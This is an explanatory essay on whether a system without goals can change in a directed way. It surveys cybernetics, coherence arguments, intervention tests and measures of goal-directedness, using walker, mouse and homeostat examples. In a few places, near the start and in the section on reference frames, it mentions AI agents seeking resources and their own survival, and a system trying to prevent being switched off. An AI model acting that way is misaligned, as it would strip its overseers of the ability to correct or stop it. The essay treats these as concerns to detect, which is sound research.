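# Can a system without goals or interests change in a directed way?

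## The argument and the terms it uses

Directed change is change with a predictable drift, meaning that its expected net movement over time is not zero. Someone who understands the process can therefore predict which way the system will probably move. A crystal growing in salt water and a student learning to type both change in this way. A speck of dust in still air moves constantly, but nobody can predict which side of its starting point it will be on in a minute.

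People often explain directed change in living things by purpose. From the 1940s on, cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, offered an account of purpose that requires neither a mind nor a vital force. Principia Cybernetica's *Goal-directedness*, a reference article by Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, describes goals as states that a system works to reach and hold against disturbance, as a thermostat holds a room's temperature. If a goal can produce directed change, the next question is whether directed change always needs a goal.

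The answer matters to people who design artificial intelligence (AI). Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Agents* that an AI agent that competently pursues a goal may also seek resources and its own survival as means to that goal, and that its behaviour can go wrong in conditions its designers did not foresee. One response is to build AI without goals. A four-step argument seems to show that this cannot work, at least for any system that is supposed to develop.

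### The four steps

Here, "variations" means the alternatives that a process produces, such as mutations, trial movements or guesses, before anything keeps or drops them.

1. Directed change differs from random change because something keeps some variations and drops others.
2. Keeping and dropping need a criterion, which makes variations last or disappear according to their results.
3. The criterion is internal to the system that changes.
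4. An internal criterion is an objective, a preference or an interest.

It follows that a system with no objective, preference or interest cannot change in a directed way. It may fluctuate, but the fluctuations produce no average change in any direction. If builders set out to make an AI without goals, either they succeed and it never develops in any direction, or it does develop and has a goal they overlooked. The second possibility is more worrying because the builders won't check a goal they believe is absent.

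The psychologists Mark Bickhard and Donald Campbell defend steps 1 and 2 in *Variations in Variation and Selection* (2003). They ask what could explain why a process satisfies a constraint it was free to violate. The process might have been lucky, guided beforehand, or aimed by someone. But aiming is a form of guidance, and guidance is itself either lucky or the product of earlier selection, so only luck and selection remain. They add that luck almost never explains a fit that occurs regularly.

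Bickhard and Campbell's own examples, though, count against the rest of the argument. Gravel on a road tends to end up at the edges because passing tyres knock the stones about, and a stone that lands at the edge stays there, out of the tyres' reach. The stones need no bias towards the edge. Bickhard and Campbell call such a resting place an absorbing condition, meaning that a stone has some chance of getting in and practically none of getting out. A stone with no other trap to fall into is therefore certain to get there eventually. This is selection by a criterion, but the criterion lies in the traffic and the shape of the road, outside any stone, so step 3 fails. In a growing crystal the criterion is internal, since the crystal's surface holds molecules that strike it in the right position and orientation and lets the others go. But the surface holds them because they lose energy on binding,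 and nobody would say the crystal has an objective, so step 4 fails. Bickhard and Campbell list explanation by goals as a separate kind of explanation that requires an agent capable of having goals.

### Glanville: every stable system has a goal

*A Ship without a Rudder* (1997), by the British cybernetician Ranulph Glanville, might support the second half of the argument. Glanville starts from stability. A yacht is stable on its course, a thermostat keeps a temperature stable, and a living thing is stable in that it goes on living. He argues that judging any of these stable requires a reference point, which is the goal, such as the buoy the yacht is heading for or the set temperature. A reference point that moved around would be no use, so the goal must be stable too. By the same reasoning, the goal needs a goal of its own, and so does that further goal.

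Glanville accepts this regress and describes three forms it can take. The chain of goals may never end, a goal may be its own goal, or the goal and the system may be each other's goals, as if the yacht and the buoy each took its bearings from the other. On Glanville's account, a chain that appears to stop has closed into one of the two circular forms. A later paper, *The purpose of second-order cybernetics* (2004), describes the same circularity in the thermostat. The switch on the wall turns the boiler on and off, but the heat from the boiler also turns the switch on and off, so calling either one the controller is arbitrary.

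Glanville then argues, in what he calls an inversion, that if stability implies a goal, a stable system with no visible goal must have an invisible one inside it. Such a system, the ship without a rudder, need not behave regularly, because stability in this sense requires only that it continue to exist. It "may go anywhere, while still being stable". An outside observer would call its behaviour random, but it is stable throughout in relation to its hidden goal.

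This claim is much weaker than step 4, though it sounds stronger. Glanville writes that it does not matter whether the system "actually" has a goal within, since nobody outside can look. An observer who decides that the system is stable has thereby assigned it a goal. The 2004 paper states more bluntly that purpose is a relationship that the observer makes and then describes, and adds in a footnote that we can never know whether there is a goal. Step 4 needs a goal that actually keeps certain variations and drops others, which a goal that exists only in the observer's description cannot do. Under this definition, anything that lasts long enough for someone to talk about it also has a goal, including a paperweight. A designer who learned that a goal-free AI had a goal in this sense would have no reason to change the design.

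A second gap is that Glanville infers goals from stability, but the four-step argument depends on inferring them from direction. He assigns hidden goals to systems whose behaviour shows no pattern to an observer, so his reasoning does not show that direction is a sign of a goal.

The philosopher Mark Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, rejects a proposal related to Glanville's, that a system has a goal only relative to human interest in it. There are surely living things that nobody will ever discover, and they have goals even though nobody takes an interest in them. A person may also care very much whether a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl, but that doesn't give the marble and bowl a goal. If Bedau is right, the goals that Glanville's observers assign are not goals and cannot support step 4. Step 4 would be true of everything if Glanville is right, and would therefore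 rule nothing out.

### Yudkowsky: the tortoise and the rock

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk and rationality, deals with a regress of the same shape and stops it differently. Yudkowsky's *Created Already in Motion* (2008) takes its regress from Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). In Carroll's dialogue the Tortoise accepts two premises from Euclid:

- (A) if two things each equal a third, they also equal one another;
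- (B) two sides of a certain triangle each equal some third length.

The Tortoise does not accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other, because it does not yet accept that Z follows from the premises (A) and (B). Achilles asks it to grant (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C and has Achilles write it down, but still does not accept Z. It would first need to grant (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. When the narrator returns months later, Achilles has written a thousand and one steps in his notebook, with several million to come.

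Achilles goes wrong by offering more premises, because a written premise cannot produce a conclusion by itself. The Tortoise lacks what Yudkowsky calls a dynamic, a process that runs and adds Y to the stock of beliefs whenever X and "if X then Y" are already there. A rock has no such process, so no number of premises would lead it to a conclusion. A mind must therefore be "created already in motion", in the words of the title, because no argument can give a dynamic to a thing that has none. A dynamic does not need a second dynamic to start it, because it is by definition something that happens without an instruction.

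This shows that something in the system must already be running before information can change it. Yudkowsky calls this a "dynamic", and a system can have a dynamic without having an objective, so a system without goals need not be like the rock. Suppose a mind believes X, "if X then Y", and "if Y then W", and its only dynamic is the one the Tortoise lacks. It will add Y and then W, and it will never delete anything. Its set of beliefs changes in one predictable direction, but nothing in it compares a larger set with a smaller one or steers towards either.

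Yudkowsky's other example comes closer to an objective. A mind may believe that pulling a toddler off the train tracks is "fuzzle", a made-up word, and still do nothing, unless it also has a dynamic that sends whatever it believes to be fuzzle to the part that acts. If the mind also applies the label according to what each action would bring about, it has an objective in the ordinary sense. So an objective needs a dynamic to carry it out, but many dynamics carry out no objective. This also answers Glanville's regress, because the mechanism that applies a criterion need not have a goal of its own.

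### Direction, selection, objective, interest

Direction, selection, having an objective and having an interest are separate properties, but the four-step argument moves through them in that order as if each implied the next.

Direction is a statistical property that a process has whenever its expected movement is not zero, as when a log floats down a river. Selection adds a criterion that makes some variations last. This criterion may lie outside the thing that changes, as in the gravel example.

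An objective is a criterion that steers a system's own behaviour towards an outcome and redirects that behaviour when circumstances change. Philosophers have found it hard to say how this differs from simply settling into a stable state. Ernest Nagel, whose account Samir Okasha reviews in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), proposed two marks of goal-directedness. Plasticity means that the system can reach the end state by different routes and from different starting points, and persistence means that it compensates when something pushes it off course. Bedau objects that a marble settling in a bowl has both. Requiring at least two independent variables excludes the marble, but still counts a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature as goal-directed. That pendulum is excluded if the system must have two independent restoring forces, but a pendulum with a steel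 bob and a magnet underneath still qualifies.

Principia Cybernetica proposes a different condition, that a goal-directed system must intervene to hold a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. A system that is merely stable returns to its equilibrium without doing any work. Heylighen, in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (2022), likewise interprets a goal as an attractor, a state towards which a system's dynamics carry it, that lies far from equilibrium. This condition rules out marbles and pendulums, but it is less clear that it rules out a candle flame, which burns fuel to maintain the heat it needs to keep burning.

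A more promising approach is to block the system's path and see whether it finds another way to the same end. William James described the idea in *The Principles of Psychology*, in a passage that The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* reproduces. Iron filings move straight toward a magnet, and Romeo moves just as directly toward Juliet. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against it forever, because their path is fixed. Romeo's end is fixed but his path is not, so he climbs a wall that stands between him and Juliet.

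Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese lies on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1, and because of ice the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability only 0.75. Heading right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and heading left gets it with probability 0.3. If the two cheese probabilities are swapped and the mouse, once it learns this, switches to heading left, then it had been heading right to get the cheese. The procedure can serve as an intervention test, in which an experimenter alters what a system's actions would lead to and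 checks whether its behaviour adapts.

Biologists do something similar to identify an animal's goal. Freshwater plankton move up and down over the course of a day. As Okasha recounts, the philosopher Larry Wright argued that experiments with artificial light could reveal the goal of this behaviour, a roughly constant light level. Natural selection probably favoured the behaviour for a different reason, such as avoiding predators. The criterion that shaped the plankton therefore differs from the objective that steers them, even though it produced that objective.

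Step 4 also mentions preferences. A preference is a ranking of outcomes that a system's choices express. As with an objective, the difficulty is showing that the ranking affects what the system does.

An interest, unlike an objective, is a stake of the system's own, so that things can go well or badly for it. Joel Feinberg, in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (1974), held that many of the higher animals have interests because they have appetites, urges and rudimentary purposes, whose combined satisfaction makes up their own good. Other philosophers require less. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, argue that behaviour succeeds or fails by norms grounded in the self-maintenance of autonomous systems, which are systems whose own activity keeps them going. A heat-seeking missile has an objective on any reasonable test but no interest on either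 of these views, since it destroys itself when it succeeds. A patient under anaesthetic has a strong interest in the surgeon's care but is not directing anything.

Bedau would resist such a clean separation. He thinks that accounts of goals that leave out value fail for that reason, and that a real goal has to involve something good. But this makes step 4 harder to defend. If a criterion must involve some good to count as a goal, fewer internal criteria will qualify, and more directed change will count as happening without a goal.

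### A walker with a coin

A small example helps distinguish the four properties. A walker starts at zero on a long line and tosses a coin a hundred times. Each toss calls for one step forward or one step back. Five versions of the walker differ only in what happens to those steps. The ground rises in the forward direction, but only the last walker can detect the rise.

| Walker | Average position after 100 tosses | Average after 100 more, with the high ground moved to the other side |
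|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | 0 |
| Coin that lands forward 60% of the time | 20 | 40 |
| Fair coin, with a reflecting floor at zero | about 8 | about 11 |
| Fair coin, with backward steps blocked | 50 | 100 |
| Fair coin, keeping a step only if a sensor reads higher ground | 50 | 0 |

The first walker has no direction. After a hundred tosses, its typical distance from the average (the standard deviation) is the square root of 100, or 10 steps, but it is as likely to be behind zero as ahead of it.

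On average, the second walker takes 60 steps forward and 40 back, a net gain of 20. It keeps every step it takes, so step 1 of the argument is false of it. A defender could ask where the bias came from, and might appeal to Bickhard and Campbell's view that guidance comes from either luck or earlier selection. But luck is enough to explain this bias, since a single accident that bent the coin would produce a steady drift for as long as the coin lasts. Luck cannot easily explain a regular fit with some requirement, but the walker's forward drift doesn't fit any requirement.

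The third walker has a fair coin and a floor that turns any step below zero into a step forward. After 100 tosses, it is on average √(2 × 100/π), or about 8, steps ahead, which is also the first walker's average distance from zero in either direction. The floor changes only about four of the hundred steps, because the walker is at zero for about eight tosses and about half of those would take it below zero. Each change replaces a step back with a step forward, a gain of two steps, so these changes account for the whole drift.

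For the fourth walker, a catch in the mechanism blocks every backward step, so the walker stays put when a toss would have sent it back. About half the tosses produce a step forward, and the average is 50. A mechanism that makes steps easy in one direction and blocked or rare in the other is a ratchet, and living things have ratchets too. Heylighen (1993), in *Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, treats asymmetric transitions of this kind as a principle independent of selective retention. Even if the catch counts as applying a criterion, "not backwards", and the fourth walker therefore satisfies steps 1 and 2, its movement can't show whether it satisfies step 3, because the track would look the same whether the catch was in the walker's boots or in the pavement.

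The fifth walker tries each step, compares the height before and after, and returns to where it was if the ground is not higher. While the ground rises ahead, it keeps the forward steps and undoes the backward ones, so it too averages 50, with the same spread of 5 as the ratchet walker. An observer with only the two walkers' positions after each toss could not tell which was which.

The two walkers behave differently when the high ground moves to the other side. The ratchet walker continues downhill, and its average position after the second hundred tosses is 100. The sensor-guided walker turns round and on average is back at zero. Its direction depended on where its steps led, so it has an objective in the sense defined above. It would adapt even if someone reversed its controls, so that "forward" moved it back, because its response to each step depends on where the step ends. By contrast,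 Kenton and colleagues note that an existing thermostat will not adapt if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adapts the same idea to AI systems under the name "functional agency", but also requires that the system can represent how actions relate to outcomes. The sensor-guided walker has no such representation, since it just tries a step and checks the result. It also has no interests on Feinberg's view, because it has no appetites, or on Barandiaran and Rama's, because standing on high ground does nothing to keep it in existence.

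The result of the test also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat together with its designers as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known that the heater cooled the room. Similarly, suppose an engineer fitted the ratchet walker's catch because the high ground lay ahead, and would reverse it on learning that the high ground had moved. The engineer and the walker together pass the test, although the walker alone still fails it. In this case, the walker's direction comes from the engineer's objective.

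## A robot that only twitches: goals that fit any behaviour

The ratchet walker fails the intervention test, but a defender of step 4 could write down an objective that fits its behaviour, such as getting as far forward as possible. An observer can do this for any system. An as-if objective is a function that a system behaves as though it were maximising, whether or not anything in the system computes it. If having an as-if objective were enough for step 4, every AI that anyone could build would have a goal.

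Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used a twitching robot to show how little an as-if objective tells us. Fernandez points out in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* that the robot does not want to twitch and does nothing to make sure it can keep twitching.

### A perfect maximiser

Shah was answering an argument about advanced AI that starts from expected utility theory. In this theory, an agent gives each outcome a number, its utility, and picks the action with the highest average utility, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Coherence arguments are meant to show that agents who choose in any other way lose out by their own standards. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap to a preferred fruit. Starting with an apple, they can pay three pennies and end up with an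 apple again. Some people concluded that a superintelligent AI would avoid such losses, so it would maximise expected utility and therefore pursue goals.

Shah's objection is that everything maximises expected utility for some choice of utilities. Let h be the history of the world so far and let a be the robot's next action. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if a is what the robot in fact does after h, and 0 otherwise.

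If the robot twitches left, left and right in its first three seconds, it scores 3, and no other sequence could have scored more than 2. The robot therefore maximises U perfectly, even if a random number generator drives its motors, because the history can include the numbers generated so far.

People often have preferences over whole histories, so letting utility depend on them is less of a cheat than it may seem. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up in the same place with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited them, because they wanted to spend time in Paris and then come back. The person with the apple may likewise have wanted that particular series of swaps.

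Nobody can write U down without already knowing what the robot will do, so U cannot help anyone predict the robot. Fernandez compares using it as an explanation to saying that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it. U also fails to separate directed change from random change, which was the point of the four steps. The fair-coin walker and the ratchet walker both perfectly maximise a function of this kind, although only the ratchet walker has a direction. In this sense both walkers, and even a paperweight, must have some objective, so a builder learns nothing about a particular AI from hearing that it has one. The goals that Glanville's observers assign have the same defect.

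### Conley's theorem and a population that goes in circles

U can fit any behaviour because it takes the whole history and the action as inputs. An as-if objective that depended only on the system's present state would be more informative. In 1978 the mathematician Charles Conley published a theorem on when such a function exists for a system that changes over time.

The theorem is about flows. A flow is a rule that gives a system's future state from its present state and the time elapsed. It involves no chance, does not depend on how the system reached its present state, and is continuous, so nearby starting points stay close together for at least a while. The set of possible states must also be compact, which roughly means that it is bounded and includes its edges. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) states that every such system has a continuous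 function V, with values between 0 and 1, that falls along every path outside the system's recurrent part.

Coffee cooling in a room at 20 °C is a simple case. From any temperature up to 100 °C, the coffee moves towards 20 °C, so V can be the difference between its temperature and 20 °C, divided by 80. V is 1 at 100 °C, 0.5 at 60 °C, and approaches 0 as the coffee cools. The coffee behaves as though it were trying to minimise V, but nothing in the cup compares temperatures. The theorem guarantees a function like V for every flow of this kind, so the existence of V is not evidence of a goal.

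The recurrent part consists of the states that the system can return to, in a broad sense of "return". It includes states that never change, states on a cycle, and any state that the system could get back to with occasional tiny jumps, however small those jumps have to be. Milionis and colleagues compare the jumps to a computer's rounding errors, manipulated by an adversary to make the system appear to be on a cycle. V stays constant on each connected piece of the recurrent part.

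So when a deterministic system of this kind changes without ever returning to an earlier state, there is always an as-if objective that fits the change. This is probably the true claim closest to the four-step argument. But V only describes the direction of the change and may play no part in causing it.

Some change also has a definite order without ever leaving the recurrent part. Imagine a very large population whose members play rock-paper-scissors with each other, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. In the replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in games, a strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its average payoff minus the population's average payoff. The growth rates here are:

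- rock: the share of scissors minus the share of paper;
- paper: the share of rock minus the share of scissors;
- scissors: the share of paper minus the share of rock.

Suppose that 60% play rock, 20% paper and 20% scissors. Paper is growing at a rate of 0.4, scissors is shrinking at the same rate, and rock is at its peak. Later paper reaches 60%, then scissors, then rock again. The three growth rates always add up to zero, so the product of the three shares stays constant, here at 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024. The population therefore goes round a closed loop forever in the same order. No function of the shares can keep falling all the way round the loop, because it must return to its starting value when the shares do.

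Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019) describe a version with chance in *α-Rank*. Fifty individuals all play one strategy until a single mutant plays another, which then either takes over or dies out. Under their formula, with the payoffs above and the strength of selection they use, a mutant that beats the others has about an 18% chance of taking over, while one that loses to them has a chance of about 1 in 100,000. Rock therefore gives way to paper, paper to scissors, and scissors to rock, and in the long run the population spends a third of its time playing each strategy.

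The number of laps keeps growing, so the change is directed, and an observer can confidently predict the next strategy. But the number of laps can't be determined from the present state alone. An observer who counts laps is again using the history, and any behaviour can be described as if it pursued an objective when that objective may depend on history.

The example is also relevant to step 4. The population has a criterion, since strategies spread if they do better than average and become rarer if they do worse. But the criterion doesn't rank the three strategies, because each beats one of the others and loses to the third. So it isn't a preference, and it doesn't steer the population towards any outcome.

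### Goals that help with prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Fernandez applies this idea to Shah's robot and distinguishes two ways attributing a goal can help.

Attributing a goal to a system can help predict its behaviour by saving effort. A patient person could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but it is usually much easier to ask what one would do in its position to win. Shah replied that many people without technical training have no better model of a laptop than that it is pursuing some goal, and that this is no reason to worry that laptops will take over the world. His reply counts against this version of the proposal because how much effort a goal saves depends on what the observer knows.

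The other way is to give a shorter description. Suppose you have to send someone a computer program that predicts the robot. You could send one that prints "twitch" over and over, or one that models the whole world, works out what each possible movement would cause, and picks the movement that maximises U. The second program is much longer and predicts no better, so on this account the robot has no goal. This account depends less on the observer. The length of a program does depend on the language it is written in, but a translator between two languages has a fixed length, so the length of the shortest program differs between them by at most a constant.

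But for a simple system, that constant can be larger than the difference in question. Kenton and colleagues make a related objection to definitions based on compression. If a system makes a single choice between two options, its behaviour already has a very short description, which no goal could shorten. They also object that such definitions depend only on what a system actually does, so the rock that happens to fit the pipe may count as an agent.

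### Cutting the links between actions and outcomes

The intervention test avoids both problems because it depends on what the system would do if its actions had different effects. Suppose someone crosses the twitching robot's wires, so that the signal for the left arm now moves the right arm. A robot that wanted to move its left arm would switch signals once it noticed. Shah's robot would keep sending the same signals, even if every twitch drained its battery. U doesn't help it pass, since U rewards the signals themselves, whatever they lead to.

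Kenton and colleagues also use interventions to find out which outcome a system pursues. In their example, a mouse on ice adapts to changes in how slippery the ice is and where the cheese is likely to be. To test whether the mouse values its position in itself, the experimenter makes the chance of getting cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it valued its position only as a way to get cheese.

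A second check removes all effects of the mouse's choice. A real objective should then stop influencing the choice, so if the mouse still changed its choice when the cheese moved, the experiment would only have triggered a reaction.

The test does require a system that can find out about the change, for instance through repeated trials. In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from rewards. Once training ends and the policy is frozen, it generally won't adapt to a change in what its actions do. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy, even if the policy is very good at getting what its training rewarded.

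### A score for goal-directedness

The intervention test gives a yes or a no, whereas *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness. To compute it, an observer proposes a utility function. For each level of success the system could achieve, the observer takes the most random behaviour that achieves it, to assume as little as possible beyond the goal. The observer then picks whichever of these behaviours best predicts what the system does. The score is the average log probability that this behaviour assigns to the system's actual choices, minus the same average for random guessing.

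In their example, a mouse sees cheese on the left or the right and heads towards it with probability 0.8. The best prediction also gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8, so its average natural log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Blind guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because it is equally predictable from a goal involving cheese. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark such cases.

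A further experiment used a small simulated world in which an agent has to reach a goal region without being blown off a cliff. As the region grew, the best policy's goal-directedness score for reaching it fell. Success is weaker evidence that a system was aiming at a goal when many ways of behaving would achieve it.

The measure still has the problem of U if the utility function may depend on the system's own actions. Every policy that leaves nothing to chance then gets the maximum score, including a robot's fixed pattern of twitches. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that it would not be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs. Their remedy is to measure goal-directedness towards something other than the system's actions, such as where the cheese ends up. A system always scores 0 for outcomes it cannot affect, so if twitching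 changes nothing else in the room, the robot scores 0 for everything else there.

A high score still doesn't show that anything inside the system compares outcomes. If each toss counts as a decision and the utility function is "further forward is better", the walker whose coin lands forward 60% of the time scores about 0.02 per toss, or 2 over a hundred tosses, because its coin is biased. The ratchet walker and the sensor-guided walker are a harder case. If keeping or losing a step counts as the decision and height as the utility, both get the maximum score while the ground rises ahead of them, although only the sensor-guided walker has an objective.

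MacDermott and colleagues recognise this limit. Their score describes behaviour under the observed conditions, and they suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals from spurious ones. They also recommend treating the score as evidence about goals, so a low score does not prove that a goal is absent.

### Does the answer depend on who is looking?

Two papers from 2025 argue that goal-directedness is never a fact about a system alone. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) take an agent to be something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in light of that goal. They argue that an observer has to make some choice before judging whether a system meets each condition, and they call the set of choices a reference frame. For example, a person's stick may count as part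 of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Whether something is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer includes in the causal model, and Kenton and colleagues accept that this is true of their own method.

According to Abel and colleagues, whether a system has a goal also depends on the observer's standards. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 °C could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss these goals as meaningless, an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations. Even adaptation depends on what the observer counts as a change. The sensor-guided walker turns round when the high ground moves, but its rule, "keep a step if it leads higher", stays the same, so an observer who counts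 only changes of rule will say that it has not adapted.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reach a similar conclusion using the example of a mouse. If there is no cheese in the grid, no route is better than any other, and nobody can tell a mouse looking for cheese from one wandering at random. Even when there is cheese, the mouse's behaviour may not reveal whether it wants this piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry. To look for goals inside neural networks, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measures of goal-directedness show how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

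The experiment with the weights supports this less than it might seem to. The two groups of networks had learned to sort different data, so running them on examples from each task would probably have shown which group was which. A difference in what the networks do can be objective even if it is hard to read from the weights.

The puzzles about the mouse also have partial answers. To test whether a mouse is after cheese, an experimenter needs to put some cheese in the grid, since a score of 0 in an empty grid is no evidence either way. To test whether the mouse wants cheese or an end to hunger, the experimenter can feed it something else first. Such experiments will never narrow the goal down to one exact description, but they can rule out many.

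More generally, something can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. A passenger walking forward through a train may be moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground, and neither figure is a matter of opinion. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame for agency, though they suggest that predictive or explanatory power could guide the choice. Often the question a builder wants to answer will determine the frame. A builder who worries that a system will try to prevent people from switching it off would draw the boundary around the system as deployed and treat whether it stays on as the relevant outcome. The builder can then change which actions keep the system on and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools, provided people state the assumptions behind them.

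If the sceptics are right, that does not help the defender of step 4. Builders who find no goal in their AI and a critic who finds one could both be correct, each relative to a different frame, so the builders would not have overlooked anything.

### Can a weak goal grow stronger?

Even if the twitching robot has no goal, systems like it might come to have one. Grace argues that Shah's construction leaves out what happens inside a system. An observer can always find a utility function that makes the behaviour look coherent, but the system may have conflicting preferences of its own. If so, it has a reason to change, however coherent it looks from outside.

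Grace's example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 membership offered. This series of purchases maximises some utility function. But suppose the program prefers its user to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these preferences differently from one purchase to the next. Then it is wasting money by its own standards, and correcting this would change what it buys.

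It isn't obvious that a machine has preferences apart from its behaviour, so Grace uses an analogy of two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there. The other couple is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars are standing still, but the second will probably drive off once the couple agrees where to go.

Grace expects that resolving such conflicts will usually make a system more goal-directed. A creature that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on twelve than to start preferring some complicated sequence of trades. It will then waste less effort working against itself. Grace does not claim to know how strong this pressure is, and notes that humans still make some incoherent choices after hundreds of thousands of years.

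Shah replied in the discussion under the LessWrong version of Grace's essay. Shah agreed that the argument works if a system already cares about reasonably simple things, but the argument then assumes goal-directedness from the start. Shah's point was that coherence arguments don't show that a system must care about something merely because it is superintelligent. Shah thought it questionable, for instance, whether the language model GPT-3 cared about anything.

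The two largely agreed once Grace distinguished between weakly having goals (having some drive towards something at least sometimes) and strongly having them (pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively). Coherence pressure may move a system from the first to the second. Both thought it probably has no effect on a system with no goals at all, and neither knew how strong it is in other systems. In the same discussion, Richard Ngo raised the more basic doubt that nobody has yet explained what it means for a real system to have internal preferences. Grace's attempt to say what counts as one relies on behaviour, so Shah's construction applies to it.

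If Grace is right, systems with weak goals change in a directed way, towards stronger goals. The twitching robot has no conflicting preferences to resolve, so it would not change this way by itself. But Grace also mentions pressure from a system's makers and from competition with other systems, which does not require the robot to care about anything. For example, an owner who wants the floor swept has a good reason to rebuild the robot.

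## Ashby's homeostat and the swimming bacterium: random change with a stopping rule

An owner who doesn't know how to rewire a twitching robot could still change the wiring at random and stop once the robot sweeps the floor. In the 1940s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, that does something like this to itself. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food by a related method. In both, the individual changes have no direction, and the overall direction comes from a rule for when to change again and when to carry on. These are the best cases for the four-step argument because each system contains something that keeps or drops variations according to their results.

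### A machine that rewires itself

Ashby wanted to know how a brain made of ordinary physical parts could learn to behave better. His example in *Design for a Brain* (1952) is a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. At first it may spit at the fire, dab at it with a paw or walk almost into it, but later it settles at a distance that keeps it warm without burning it. No single neuron has any information about fires, so Ashby needed a mechanism that would bring the parts into a working arrangement without any part representing the whole.

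The homeostat consists of four similar units, which work like this:

1. Each unit carries a magnet on a pivot. The unit sends the other three a current proportional to the magnet's angle from its central position.
2. The incoming currents pass through coils and turn the magnet. Before a current reaches its coil, one component sets its direction and another sets its strength.
3. Each unit also has a stepping switch, or uniselector, with 25 positions. Each position supplies different values for direction and strength, which Ashby took from a printed table of random numbers.
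4. If the magnet swings more than about 45° from the centre, a relay closes and the switch steps to its next position. It keeps stepping at regular intervals until the magnet comes back within the limit, and then it stays where it is.

An animal must keep certain quantities, such as its temperature, within limits to survive. Ashby called these "essential variables", and in the homeostat the angles of the four magnets play this role. The four switches have 25 positions each, which gives 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. With some combinations, the currents push a displaced magnet back to the centre, while with others they push it further out until a relay closes and a switch moves. The machine therefore discards unstable combinations and keeps the first stable one it reaches. Ashby called this property ultrastability.

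The simplest version has one unit that feeds its output back to itself. Ignoring the magnet's inertia, its angle x follows dx/dt = kx, where the switch determines k. The magnet returns to the centre if k is negative and moves towards its limit if k is positive. Ashby reversed the connection by hand, which changed the sign of k, and the magnet moved towards its limit. The next switch position happened to be stable. When he reversed the connection again, the switch went through three unstable positions before reaching a stable one. If half the positions make k negative, the first three will all fail one time in eight.

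A test with three units in a ring shows more clearly what the machine can do. At first, when magnet 1 moved down, magnet 2 followed it, magnet 3 followed magnet 2, and magnet 3 pushed magnet 1 back up. If + marks a link that passes a movement on in the same direction and − marks a link that reverses it, the product round the ring was (+)(+)(−) = −, so the ring opposed any disturbance. Ashby then reversed the link from 2 to 3. The product became (+)(−)(−) = +, and each disturbance grew. The switch could not change the link Ashby had reversed, but it controlled the link from 1 to 2. It stepped until it had reversed that link too, which made the product (−)(−)(−) = − and restored stability.

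Ashby also joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, which he had not thought of when he built the machine. The magnets became unstable, and the switches changed until they reached a setting that was stable with the fibre in place. Removing the fibre made the magnets unstable again, so the new setting's stability depended on the fibre.

An ordinary automatic pilot fails the intervention test. If a mechanic connects it to the ailerons the wrong way round, it will steepen every roll until the plane crashes. A homeostat connected the same way would pass because, as Ashby pointed out, it would steepen the roll only until the deviation set off its switches.

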